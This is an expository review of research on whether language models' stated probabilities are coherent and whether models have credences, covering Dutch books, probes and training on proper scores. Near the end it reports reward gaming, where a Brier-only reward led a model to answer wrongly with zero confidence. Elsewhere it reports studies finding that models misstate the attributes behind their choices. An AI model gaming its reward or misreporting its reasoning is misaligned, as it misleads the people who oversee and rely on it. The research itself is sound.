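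Longer reasoning didn't help in this experiment. GPT and Opus used about 400 and 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900 and came third. The models differ in many other ways, but Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model and found no sign that answers were more coherent when the wording drew more reasoning.

### Statements and their negations

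In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested simpler rules on Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model run without its reasoning mode. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither in 100 items, and what a medical text concluded in the other 60.

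For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. A tenth question asked which label was right. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, by asking the model to state them and by reading off how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" rather than "no". The table shows the results for the 480 pairs made up of a statement and its negation:

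| | Average gap from a total of 1 | Gap above 0.1 | Both above one half | Both below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |

Qwen's stated probabilities had a large gap less often than Jev's, but its gaps were much larger when they occurred. Its first-word probabilities were often low for both a statement and its negation. They averaged 0.11 for the label "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from the other, and 0.42 for its negation, for a total of only 0.53.

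Jev did worse on three labels than on two. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Li and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to answer yes to single labels. Since exactly one label applies, coherent probabilities would average 1/3 per label, but Jev's averaged 0.380. The excess of 0.047 enters the sum once when a statement is paired with its negation and three times when all the labels are added up.

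Sending Jev all ten questions in one request instead of separately made no difference to its average gap, although a person who saw the questions together could notice that two answers conflicted and change one. Jev's gaps were largest when it was unsure. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for a label was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

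Checking one rule at a time can miss contradictions that involve several answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) instead calculate the best possible Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share and divided the next day's return into four ranges. The models forecast the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three of those ranges, each in a separate session.

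In one case a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. At these prices, an opponent who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes a sure profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

The sure profit, averaged over 100 combinations of share and date, ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' average Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

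GPT-OSS-120B's low figure depended on easy questions and a plain prompt. Its incoherence rose when the researchers asked about two shares together or about several days, because more of the answers then had to be consistent with one another. The model became more coherent when told how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when told to count those returns itself and adjust the results, or when given a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the sure profit tenfold. Babic's argument concerned an ideal rule for updating, but here too, extra information sometimes made the forecasts less coherent.

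### When certainty hides incoherence

A model that is nearly always certain can pass some of these tests by default. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They also asked the second step alone, with the director's name supplied. A model should be at least as confident about the second step alone as about the full question.

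When the model stated its confidence, it broke this rule on only 4.9 per cent of questions. But its stated confidence was almost always close to 1, which left little room for one number to exceed another. The researchers then asked each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers to measure confidence. By this measure, the model was more confident about the harder question 31.0 per cent of the time.

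In another test, for each of 1,500 factual questions, Matta and colleagues added up the model's stated confidence in the different answers it had produced. Only one answer to a question can be right, so each total should be 1, but the totals were off by 5.1 on average. The model was often almost certain of several incompatible answers.

Chance could account for some of the smaller reversals behind the 31 per cent figure, because a share based on 16 answers has a standard error of up to 0.125. The method also assumes that a model's answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty. If they don't, the reversals may reflect how the model generates text rather than how confident it is.

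### Separating noise, wording and contradiction

A model's stated probabilities can be incoherent for three reasons. The model may give different answers to the same prompt, its answers may change with the wording, or its answers to related questions may contradict one another even though each stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

Random variation can make a forecaster look incoherent even if their average answers are coherent. Suppose a model's answer for rain is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, and its answer for no rain is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. The averages, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to 1, but a single pair of answers may add up to 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, and the average gap from 1 is 0.1. The gaps don't cancel out, because an experimenter who measures their size counts totals of 0.8 and 1.2 as equally bad. Sure profits from betting against the model don't cancel out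 either, because they can't be negative.

To measure random variation, Li and colleagues sent every question to Jev twice. The answers varied so little that a coherent model with the same variation would have shown an average gap of 0.013, about a fifth of the gap they found. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of Jev's incoherence. However, they used only one wording for each negation, so they can't rule out sensitivity to wording. Jev's probabilities for "not this label" and "one of the other two labels", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the gap between statements and negations.

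Potash's design is better at finding stable contradictions, because he varied the wording of each question and looked for contradictions that persisted. But he asked each question only once per wording, so the variation in answers between wordings also includes random variation. In every conditional question, he also told the model to suppose it had learned something "from a completely reliable check". If a model misunderstood that phrase, the resulting gap would appear in all three wordings and look like a contradiction in its judgements.

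To separate all three sources, an experimenter has to run each of several wordings several times. Results for the same wording differ at random, averages for different wordings differ because of the wording, and any gap that remains after averaging over repeats and wordings is a stable contradiction, at least for the wordings used. Andrews and Sarkar collected the right kind of data for GPT-OSS-120B, since they ran most prompts five times and tried many variations. But their main figure is the average of five separately calculated profits, so it still includes random variation.

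People who use the answers can reduce the first kind of error by asking repeatedly, and the first two kinds by asking in different words, but neither method removes the third.

### Earlier findings and human judgement

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that language models broke simple rules about negation and conjunction, and that their errors followed patterns similar to people's. Potash notes that their test did not separate persistent incoherence from variation due to wording. Paleka and colleagues (2025) turned such checks into a betting measure for forecasting models. According to Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate, and showed that incoherent forecasts can be improved on average whatever happens. Freedman and Toni (2025) tested whether models follow the negation rule and whether they give a broader claim at least as high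 a probability as a narrower one. Like Li and colleagues, they examined both the probabilities that models state and those that can be read off the models' outputs.

The best models now have little trouble with the simplest of these tests. In Potash's experiment, the probabilities that each of the seven models gave to a set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. The remaining failures occurred mainly when a model had to infer an unstated condition and then reason through it. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation were almost perfectly consistent. But Qwen3.8-27B, also a 2026 model, still had trouble with plain negation without its reasoning mode.

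People are incoherent too, in some well-documented ways. They often judge a conjunction, such as the earlier example of a "wet and windy" day, to be more probable than one of its parts. In Potash's items with linked claims, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their other answers implied, which is consistent with this error. Gemini tended to do the opposite, so not all language models make this error.

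Li and colleagues looked for two other human patterns. People's probabilities for two alternatives usually add up to about 1, but for three or more they add up to more than 1. Jev showed this pattern, while Qwen's first-word probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71. People also tend to find an event more probable when a description lists the ways it could happen. Both models did the reverse, giving "one of the other two labels" a lower probability than "not this label". A model's resemblance to people in one respect is therefore weak evidence that it reaches its judgements in the same way.

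### Coherent but wrong, calibrated but incoherent

Coherence doesn't require accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent. These forecasts are absurd, but nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Coherent forecasts can also be uninformative. In the experiment with three labels, a model that always gave 1/3 to a label and 2/3 to its negation would satisfy every rule without reading the text.

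Calibration doesn't require coherence. Matta and colleagues point out that a model that answers 40 per cent of its questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on those questions, even though its confidence can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one. If it also reports 0.4 for each of five rival answers to the same question, the total is 2, when coherent probabilities would sum to at most 1. A calibration test that covers only the answers the model chose would not detect this.

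It is also hard to tell why a model's answers are incoherent. Matta and colleagues note that the model's underlying credences may be incoherent, or the method used to obtain them may distort them. Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1.05 on average when the model stated them and to 0.74 when the researchers read them from its first word. If Qwen has credences, at least one of these methods must misrepresent them.

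## Does a language model have a belief for a score to elicit?

Qwen's conflicting totals raise the question of whether the model has credences at all, which the probability axioms can't settle. Human forecasters can hide their beliefs or hold incoherent ones, but hardly anyone doubts that they have some. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have any.

### Five numbers for one claim

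Suppose, to take an invented case, that a language model has read a weather bulletin and a researcher wants to know its credence in rain tomorrow. The researcher tries five methods and gets five answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask for a one-word answer and read off the probability that the word is "yes" | 0.55 |
| Ask the model to state a probability | 0.80 |
| Ask 100 times whether it will rain, let the model reason first, and count the "yes" answers | 0.70 |
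| Apply a probe, a small classifier trained to read a probability of truth from the network's internal activations | 0.65 |
| Offer a ticket that pays 1 point if it rains and find the highest price at which the model buys | 0.60 |

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find problems with the first three methods. A credence is in a proposition, so the researcher needs a rule for deriving it from the probabilities a model gives to next words. A model may express agreement with "sure" or "absolutely" as well as "yes", and each gets some probability. Adding these together isn't enough, because irrelevant words such as "triangle" also get some. Counting only the words that mean yes or no ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim.

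The choice of rule can matter a lot. Suppose the model in the invented case assigns a probability of 0.55 to "yes", 0.25 to "no" and 0.20 to "probably". Taking "yes" alone gives a credence of 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by the total for "yes" and "no" gives 0.69, and counting "probably" as agreement gives 0.75. These figures may change if the researcher asks "Is it true that it will rain?" instead of "Will it rain?"

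A stated probability avoids this problem, but the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so 0.80 is one of several numbers it might have stated. Keeling and Street also point out that models learn to imitate human language. A model might state 0.80 because people often give a figure like that in similar contexts.

How often a model gives each answer depends on settings the user controls, such as the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes likely words even more likely. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible words, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 at the usual temperature of 1, "yes" would come up about 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.24. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the model was trained and sampling from all possible words. But the frequency of one-word answers then approaches the next-word probability, so it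 provides no information beyond that probability.

If the model reasons before answering, how often it gives each answer is a separate measurement, but it isn't clear that this measures credence. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain who has to answer yes or no should say yes every time, rather than 70% of the time.

The most the model would pay for the ticket depends on its preferences as well as its credence. A limit of 0.60 could come from a credence of 0.6, or from a credence of 0.8 combined with caution about bets.

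### Three ways to read the disagreement

The five numbers might all be imperfect measurements of one belief. If so, they should rise and fall together from claim to claim, and each method should distort the belief in a regular way. A stated probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and a price of 0.60 means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the stated odds are 2.67 times as high. If this ratio always holds, a claim for which the model pays up to 0.30 should get a stated probability of about 0.53. A researcher can check such predictions on new claims. Correct predictions would show that the two methods respond to the same thing, but not which of them has the right scale.

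Alternatively, the model may have an imprecise credence covering everything from 0.55 to 0.80, with each method picking out a different point in it. The spread alone is weak evidence for this, because five faulty methods could also disagree when the credence is precise. Better evidence would be a gap between the highest price at which the model buys the ticket and the lowest price at which it sells. The gap should persist when the model is offered a small bonus for trading, and should narrow as the model gets more evidence. As a control, the same methods can be applied to a coin that the prompt says is fair. If they still give values from 0.55 to 0.80 for heads, the disagreement comes from the methods.

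Finally, the model may have no single belief. The different prompts might set off different computations that share no common state. The numbers they produce would then vary more or less independently of one another from claim to claim. Changing the network's activations might also alter the probability the model states without affecting the bets it accepts.

### Inner state, interpretation or neither

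Whether any of this evidence would show that a model has beliefs depends on what beliefs are. On one view, a credence is a real inner state that combines with desires to cause behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean a state of this kind. Many of these researchers want models to be honest, and an honest report has to match something inside the model, whereas a model could give calibrated reports by imitating a calibrated person.

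Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model can navigate a simulated environment using text commands and then describe it. Credences about the environment would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes show that a network's activations contain information about which statements are true, but that information need not take the form of belief. If the strength of a model's desires happened to be correlated with the truth of statements, a probe could use those desires just as well.

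Others think that to have a belief is to behave in a way that the belief explains. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view, superficialism, on which belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and dispositions, whatever the system is made of. Freedman and Toni (2026) adopt this view in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*.

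Suppose credences of 0.60 and 0.65 predicted a model's behaviour equally well. Someone who thinks a credence merely summarises the model's choices could say there was no further fact about which was right, while someone who thinks it is an inner state would say one might be right even if nobody could find out. Keeling and Street object to the first view that such a credence gives no insight into how the model works. But people successfully explained one another's behaviour by their beliefs long before anyone could examine a brain.

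Some people deny that the notion of belief applies to language models. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Humans came to track the truth even though evolution selected them for reproducing, and a network trained to predict text could also come to track the truth.

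*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses another argument for denying that language models have beliefs, by the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang. They hold that if a language model thinks, it must be rational. But they say its premises would always be about patterns of words, and such premises don't support conclusions about the world. If its conclusions were about words too, its inferences would be correct, but it would be thinking only about words. *How LLMs Might Think* replies that a bad inference is still an inference, which is how a teacher treats a student's bad inference.

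*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a middle position, proposing that a model could have a minimal kind of belief, defined by what it does in the system, without the experience or the rich connections that may go with human belief. This kind of belief would be enough for scoring, provided that it came in degrees.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that some accounts of belief do not require an inner representation, but they recommend looking for one in language models for practical reasons. When they wrote, models did little but produce text, while researchers could inspect and alter every number inside an open network. They also doubt that scoring rules work on models as they do on people, because a model can't receive the payment and may not care about it. They propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief, and a representation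 can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first condition is accuracy. On questions where the model should know the answer, the representation should mostly be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. If the representation comes in degrees, a strictly proper score can measure its accuracy. But researchers can test only settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The condition could also exclude real beliefs, since a model trained on false text might believe that text.

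Coherence requires the representation to approximately obey the laws of logic or probability, to cover compound sentences, and to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. This requirement is too weak by itself, because a representation of what most Westerners believe can pass the same kind of test as a representation of what is true. It may also be too strong if researchers apply it strictly, since people with incoherent credences still have credences.

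A representation is uniform if researchers can read it the same way whatever the subject. Without uniformity, a probe trained on statements about cities would not work on statements about medicine. But this condition depends partly on the researchers' tools. A network might track truth differently for each subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein concede that such a network would still have beliefs in some sense. They cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark in which even positive and negative statements about cities seemed to have different "directions" of truth in the activations.

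The last condition, use, requires that the representation help determine what the model outputs. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should start to recommend something else. But the change researchers should expect depends on the model's goal, because true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar but lead them to say different things. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model produces its outputs.

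### What a probe reads

To build a probe, researchers label many statements as true or false, feed them to a model, and record its activations. They then train a classifier to recover the labels from the activations alone. Yamin, Tang and colleagues warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that the researchers' labels bring in outside information, which makes it hard to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief.

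The reading of 0.65 in the invented case shows why. If the probe is calibrated, about 65 per cent of statements with similar activations have the label "true". If the network treats all those statements as certain, it is badly overconfident, but the probe still gives 0.65 because its reading depends on the proportion of true labels. Calibrating a probe against the truth can therefore hide the errors that a study of the model's beliefs should find.

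Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes on 12 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters to label statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each statement was true, false or neither, and the "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". If the probe's most probable label for a statement was "true", the researchers counted the statement as a belief of the model. They counted "neither" as suspended judgement.

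The researchers tested how stable each belief was alongside the model's other commitments. For a believed statement P and any statement x that the model did not disbelieve, they gave the network the sentence "Given x, P" and applied a second probe. The stability of P is the share of such statements x for which the second probe's probability of "true" is above a threshold. The researchers trained this probe on labels from a truth table they chose. If x is false, the conditional sentence is labeled neither true nor false, and otherwise it has the same label as P.

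The same truth table provides a test of coherence. For example, "Given x, P" can be true only if P is true, so it should never get a higher probability of truth than P. At most 0.21 per cent of pairs satisfied this and three other requirements exactly, but the corrections needed to satisfy them were mostly small, with a median per probability of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

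These figures are root-mean-square averages over nine probabilities, so they can hide larger changes. An average of 0.062 could come from two of the nine changing by 0.13 and the rest staying the same. The test also depends heavily on the chosen truth table. In ordinary probability, learning that it is windy can make rain more likely. But Dies and colleagues use the second probe's reading as their estimate of the probability of P given x, and their definition of coherence requires that this never exceed the probability of P alone. A violation might therefore result from the truth table rather than a fault in the model.

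Another of their results counts more directly against treating probe readings as credences. In a second version of the method, they joined the two statements with "and", and found that "x and P" got a different probability from "P and x". Herrmann and Levinstein give almost exactly this case as an example of incoherence.

Still, the readings have some connection with behaviour. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the models three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" Confidence in the first answer moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was often uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval wholly above zero in only 11 combinations and wholly below it in one. This suggests that the probes pick up something relevant to how firmly a model holds an answer.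 Showing that the model uses that information would require changing the activations.

Dies and colleagues treat the readings as estimates of support for a statement rather than as observations of a uniquely defined credence. Their two ways of estimating conditional probabilities produced similar rankings of beliefs by stability but substantially different scores.

### Do choices match what models say?

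Yamin and colleagues ask, without using probes, whether a model's stated probability could be the belief behind its choices. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for heart disease in each of 100 patients, and in separate conversations it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60 are ill, the stated probability is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 are ill. But the model's choices contain information about who is ill that its statements leave out. A belief that explained the choices would have to include that information.

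The study tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices contained information that its stated probabilities did not. Knowing the choice as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by 15 per cent on average for Llama and by about 5 or 6 per cent for the others.

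Another test was whether choices shifted consistently towards actions suited to illness as the stated probability of illness rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, while the results for the other six were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same. Neither test requires the researchers to know the model's preferences. But passing both would show only that some roughly rational agent with the stated belief could have made the same choices, and a skilled deceiver could also pass.

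Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their forecasts would be scored by squared error, which is a proper score. This changed the forecasts from GPT-5 and DeepSeek about as much as asking again did, while Llama's changed considerably more. The forecasts from GPT-5 and DeepSeek may have changed so little because the models were already reporting their beliefs, or because the announcement gave them no incentive.

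Freedman and Toni compared models' choices with their stated reasons. They asked eight versions of four models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, which for a drug were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Freedman and Toni used the models' choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and then predicted choices in 100 new problems from those weights.

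The predictions were right 80.4 per cent of the time, so the choices followed a pattern. But the attribute the model named was the main one according to the fitted weights in only 61.0 per cent of cases. Some of the mismatches were in cases with small margins. In a version of the comparison based on the option the model chose, the named attribute differed from the main one in 42 per cent of cases in the quarter with the smallest margins, and in 11 per cent in the quarter with the largest.

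Freedman and Toni then looked at 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one identified by the weights. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0 per cent. The models therefore often misidentified the attribute that most influenced their choices. But they weren't naming attributes at random, because when one of the four was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, they named it in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

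The method assumes that a model adds up the advantages of each option using fixed weights, although two alternative models of the choices gave similar results. It also can't separate beliefs from desires. A heavy weight on safety might mean that the model believes safety matters most for patients' health, or that it cares about safety for its own sake. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of superficial belief, limited to these decisions. Their result is a reason to distrust a model's explanations of its choices, but a model could explain a choice badly and still state a probability that summarises its evidence well.

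### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested most directly whether a single belief lies behind a model's different answers. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three tasks: judging whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

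For each case they collected 16 answers. Three were probability reports, one as a number and two as a choice among five categories. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Some prompts presented the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. All three imply the same cut-off, because 2p − (1 − p) is positive only when p, the probability of disease, is above one third.

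Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers to a case. In their statistical model, a higher number makes a "yes" decision more likely, and the language model's stated probability equals the hidden number on average. They estimated the hidden number from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

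This worked well for the most capable models. When a model answered two cases differently, the predictions ordered them correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together. The predictions also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the relationship on two areas and tested it on the third, and when they did the same with the three ways of presenting a decision. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their cut-offs often shifted with the presentation. For instance, they tended to require a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

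This is good evidence that a capable model's answers to different prompts have a common source, at least for questions with two possible outcomes. It fits the view that the model has one belief, which each method measures with error.

The study bears less directly on imprecise credences. Smolin and Wilder added a second hidden number and found that predictions hardly improved. A second number for the width of the interval should have helped if the width varied between cases and the models chose more cautiously when it was wide. But it would have been unnecessary if the first number always determined the width, or if the width didn't affect the models' choices. Comparing the prices at which a model would buy and sell the same ticket would be a sharper test.

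The method also assumes a scale for the hidden number. In the invented case, it would treat the stated 0.80 as correct on average and the price of 0.60 as a sign that the model bets only with a margin. Treating 0.60 as the belief and 0.80 as an exaggeration would give equally good predictions if the formula were changed to match.

The common source also has a simpler explanation. All 16 prompts about a patient give the same details, including age and blood pressure history. A short program that calculated a risk score from these details and applied a different cut-off for each question would pass the test easily. Under Goldstein and Lederman's definition, that program might have a very limited belief, while someone looking for an inner state would want to know what else the program did with the score. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny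 that the findings concern belief.

### The model or the conversation?

Even if there is a belief, it may not belong to the model as a whole. Many models now reason in text before they answer, and because their words are sampled at random, the reasoning can go in different directions from the same starting point. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five times about each of 30 cases in each area. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning.

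About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning that preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another, so different runs of a model have something in common. But predictions were generally better when both sets of answers followed the same piece.

This affects what the 0.70 in the invented case could mean. The model might have had a credence near 0.7 in every run and sometimes answered "no" by chance. Or it might have become almost certain of rain in 70 runs and almost certain of dry weather in the other 30. A researcher could tell these apart by asking the model for a probability at the end of each run. In the second case, the model would not have had a credence of 0.7 in any run, and a scorer who asked only once would score whichever belief it had reached in that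 run.

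## What does training on a proper score produce if there is no belief to report?

A human forecaster who is paid according to a proper score already has a credence, works out which report has the lowest expected penalty, and gives that one. The payment influences the report but doesn't alter the credence. A network in ordinary training makes no such choice. An algorithm scores each output against the outcome and adjusts the network's parameters so that similar inputs will produce a slightly different output next time.

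### What the loss does to the output

Suppose a network gives rain a probability of 0.8 on every day with a certain pattern of cloud and pressure, and it rains on 60 per cent of those days. Under the Brier score, the algorithm moves the output by an amount proportional to its distance from the outcome. It moves the output up in proportion to 0.2 on each wet day and down in proportion to 0.8 on each dry one. The average movement is proportional to

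0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2,

so the output falls. The movements cancel only when it reaches 0.6. The network doesn't need an opinion about rain at any stage, and it doesn't need to expect a penalty.

Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result that a strictly proper score, averaged over all cases, is lowest exactly when the forecast for each input equals the distribution of outcomes that follow that input. If the input omits wind direction, days that differ only in wind direction get the same forecast, which is the frequency of rain among all of them. The same applies when the network receives the wind direction but hasn't learned to use it.

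Real networks rarely reach the lowest possible loss, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that calibration requires much less. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for relabelling its outputs would lower its average penalty. In the example, relabelling every 0.8 as 0.6 cuts the average penalty from 0.28 to 0.24. If each output already matched the frequency of rain on the days that received it, any relabelling would raise the average penalty, because the score is strictly proper. A large network can learn simple relabellings by itself, so a well-trained one should have few left that would lower its penalty.

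Training on a proper score doesn't always produce a calibrated model. Błasiok and colleagues describe data in which negative cases are spread evenly from −3 to 1 on some scale and positive cases from −1 to 3. The frequency of positive cases is therefore zero below −1, one half from −1 to 1, and one above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. Networks that memorise a small dataset can also be miscalibrated, because a low loss on the training cases doesn't ensure a low loss on new ones.

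Language models first learn to predict text one word fragment at a time, and their predictions are graded with the logarithmic score. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that this can produce calibrated answers to factual questions, although nobody had trained the models for that. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated after this first stage if they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration became unreliable after further training to follow instructions, or when the models reasoned before answering.

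Their explanation extends the relabelling argument. If a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on answers that mean "Paris" but is right only 60 per cent of the time in such cases, it could lower its loss by making every phrasing of that answer less likely. It can do this only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach. That is easier for a one-word reply than for a long calculation.

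### Why small contradictions survive

The frequencies of rain and no rain over the same days add up to 1, so a network that matches both exactly is coherent, but one that matches them only approximately may not be. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days and the network answers 0.65 for rain and 0.45 for no rain, which add up to 1.1. Each answer is off by 0.05, which adds only 0.0025 to its expected Brier penalty. On a single day, the penalty for the rain forecast is about 0.12 if it rains and 0.42 if it doesn't, so chance variation can easily hide a difference of 0.0025. It would take about 1,500 days for the average advantage of answering 0.6 instead of 0.65 to reach twice its standard error.

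A loss that scores each answer separately can favour incoherent answers over coherent ones. Answers of 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1, but each has an extra expected penalty of 0.01, four times that of the incoherent answers 0.65 and 0.45. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that some coherent pair scores better than the incoherent one whatever the weather, but the largest guaranteed improvement is only 0.005 in total. The average gap of 0.064 that Li and colleagues measured in Jev would add about 0.001 to the expected penalty for each answer if the error were split evenly between a statement and its negation.

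More data would shrink errors like these but wouldn't remove another source of contradiction, which Dragonevskiy (2026) describes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author wrote 80 per cent of the formal passages and 20 per cent of the informal ones. The model with the lowest possible loss gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. Someone who buys a ticket on the claim at 0.2 and sells one at 0.8 gains 0.6 whether or not the claim is true.

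Both numbers are correct forecasts of what the author will write, since the style is evidence about the author. They contradict each other only if users treat them as probabilities that the claim is true, because a user's choice of style is no evidence about that. Dragonevskiy accepts this and blames a mismatch between imitating a body of text and answering questions.

### Rewarding stated confidence

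Researchers usually use reinforcement learning to train the confidence that a model states in words. The model writes an answer and a number for its confidence, a program calculates a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't make it rain, the model can affect the event it is forecasting, which is whether its own answer is correct.

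If the reward depends only on the Brier score, a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on this reward. Its accuracy fell to 0.03 per cent or less on every dataset. Training on the logarithmic score had the same result.

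Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. This depends on the weight of the Brier penalty. If the program subtracts twice the penalty, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 then does better, because its reward is 0.

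Tan and colleagues compared these rewards on questions that require information from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs at random. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |

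Doubling the penalty did the most harm on hard questions, as the formula predicts. It reduced accuracy almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but made hardly any difference on another, even on problems that the model usually got wrong. So training doesn't always produce the behaviour that would earn the most reward according to the formula.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 questions of the same kind. A model rewarded only for correctness got 63.0 per cent right, with an average gap of 0.37 between its stated confidence and its accuracy. A model trained with the Brier penalty as well got 62.1 per cent right, with a gap of 0.03. On six unfamiliar datasets, the gap was 0.21 with the penalty and 0.46 without it.

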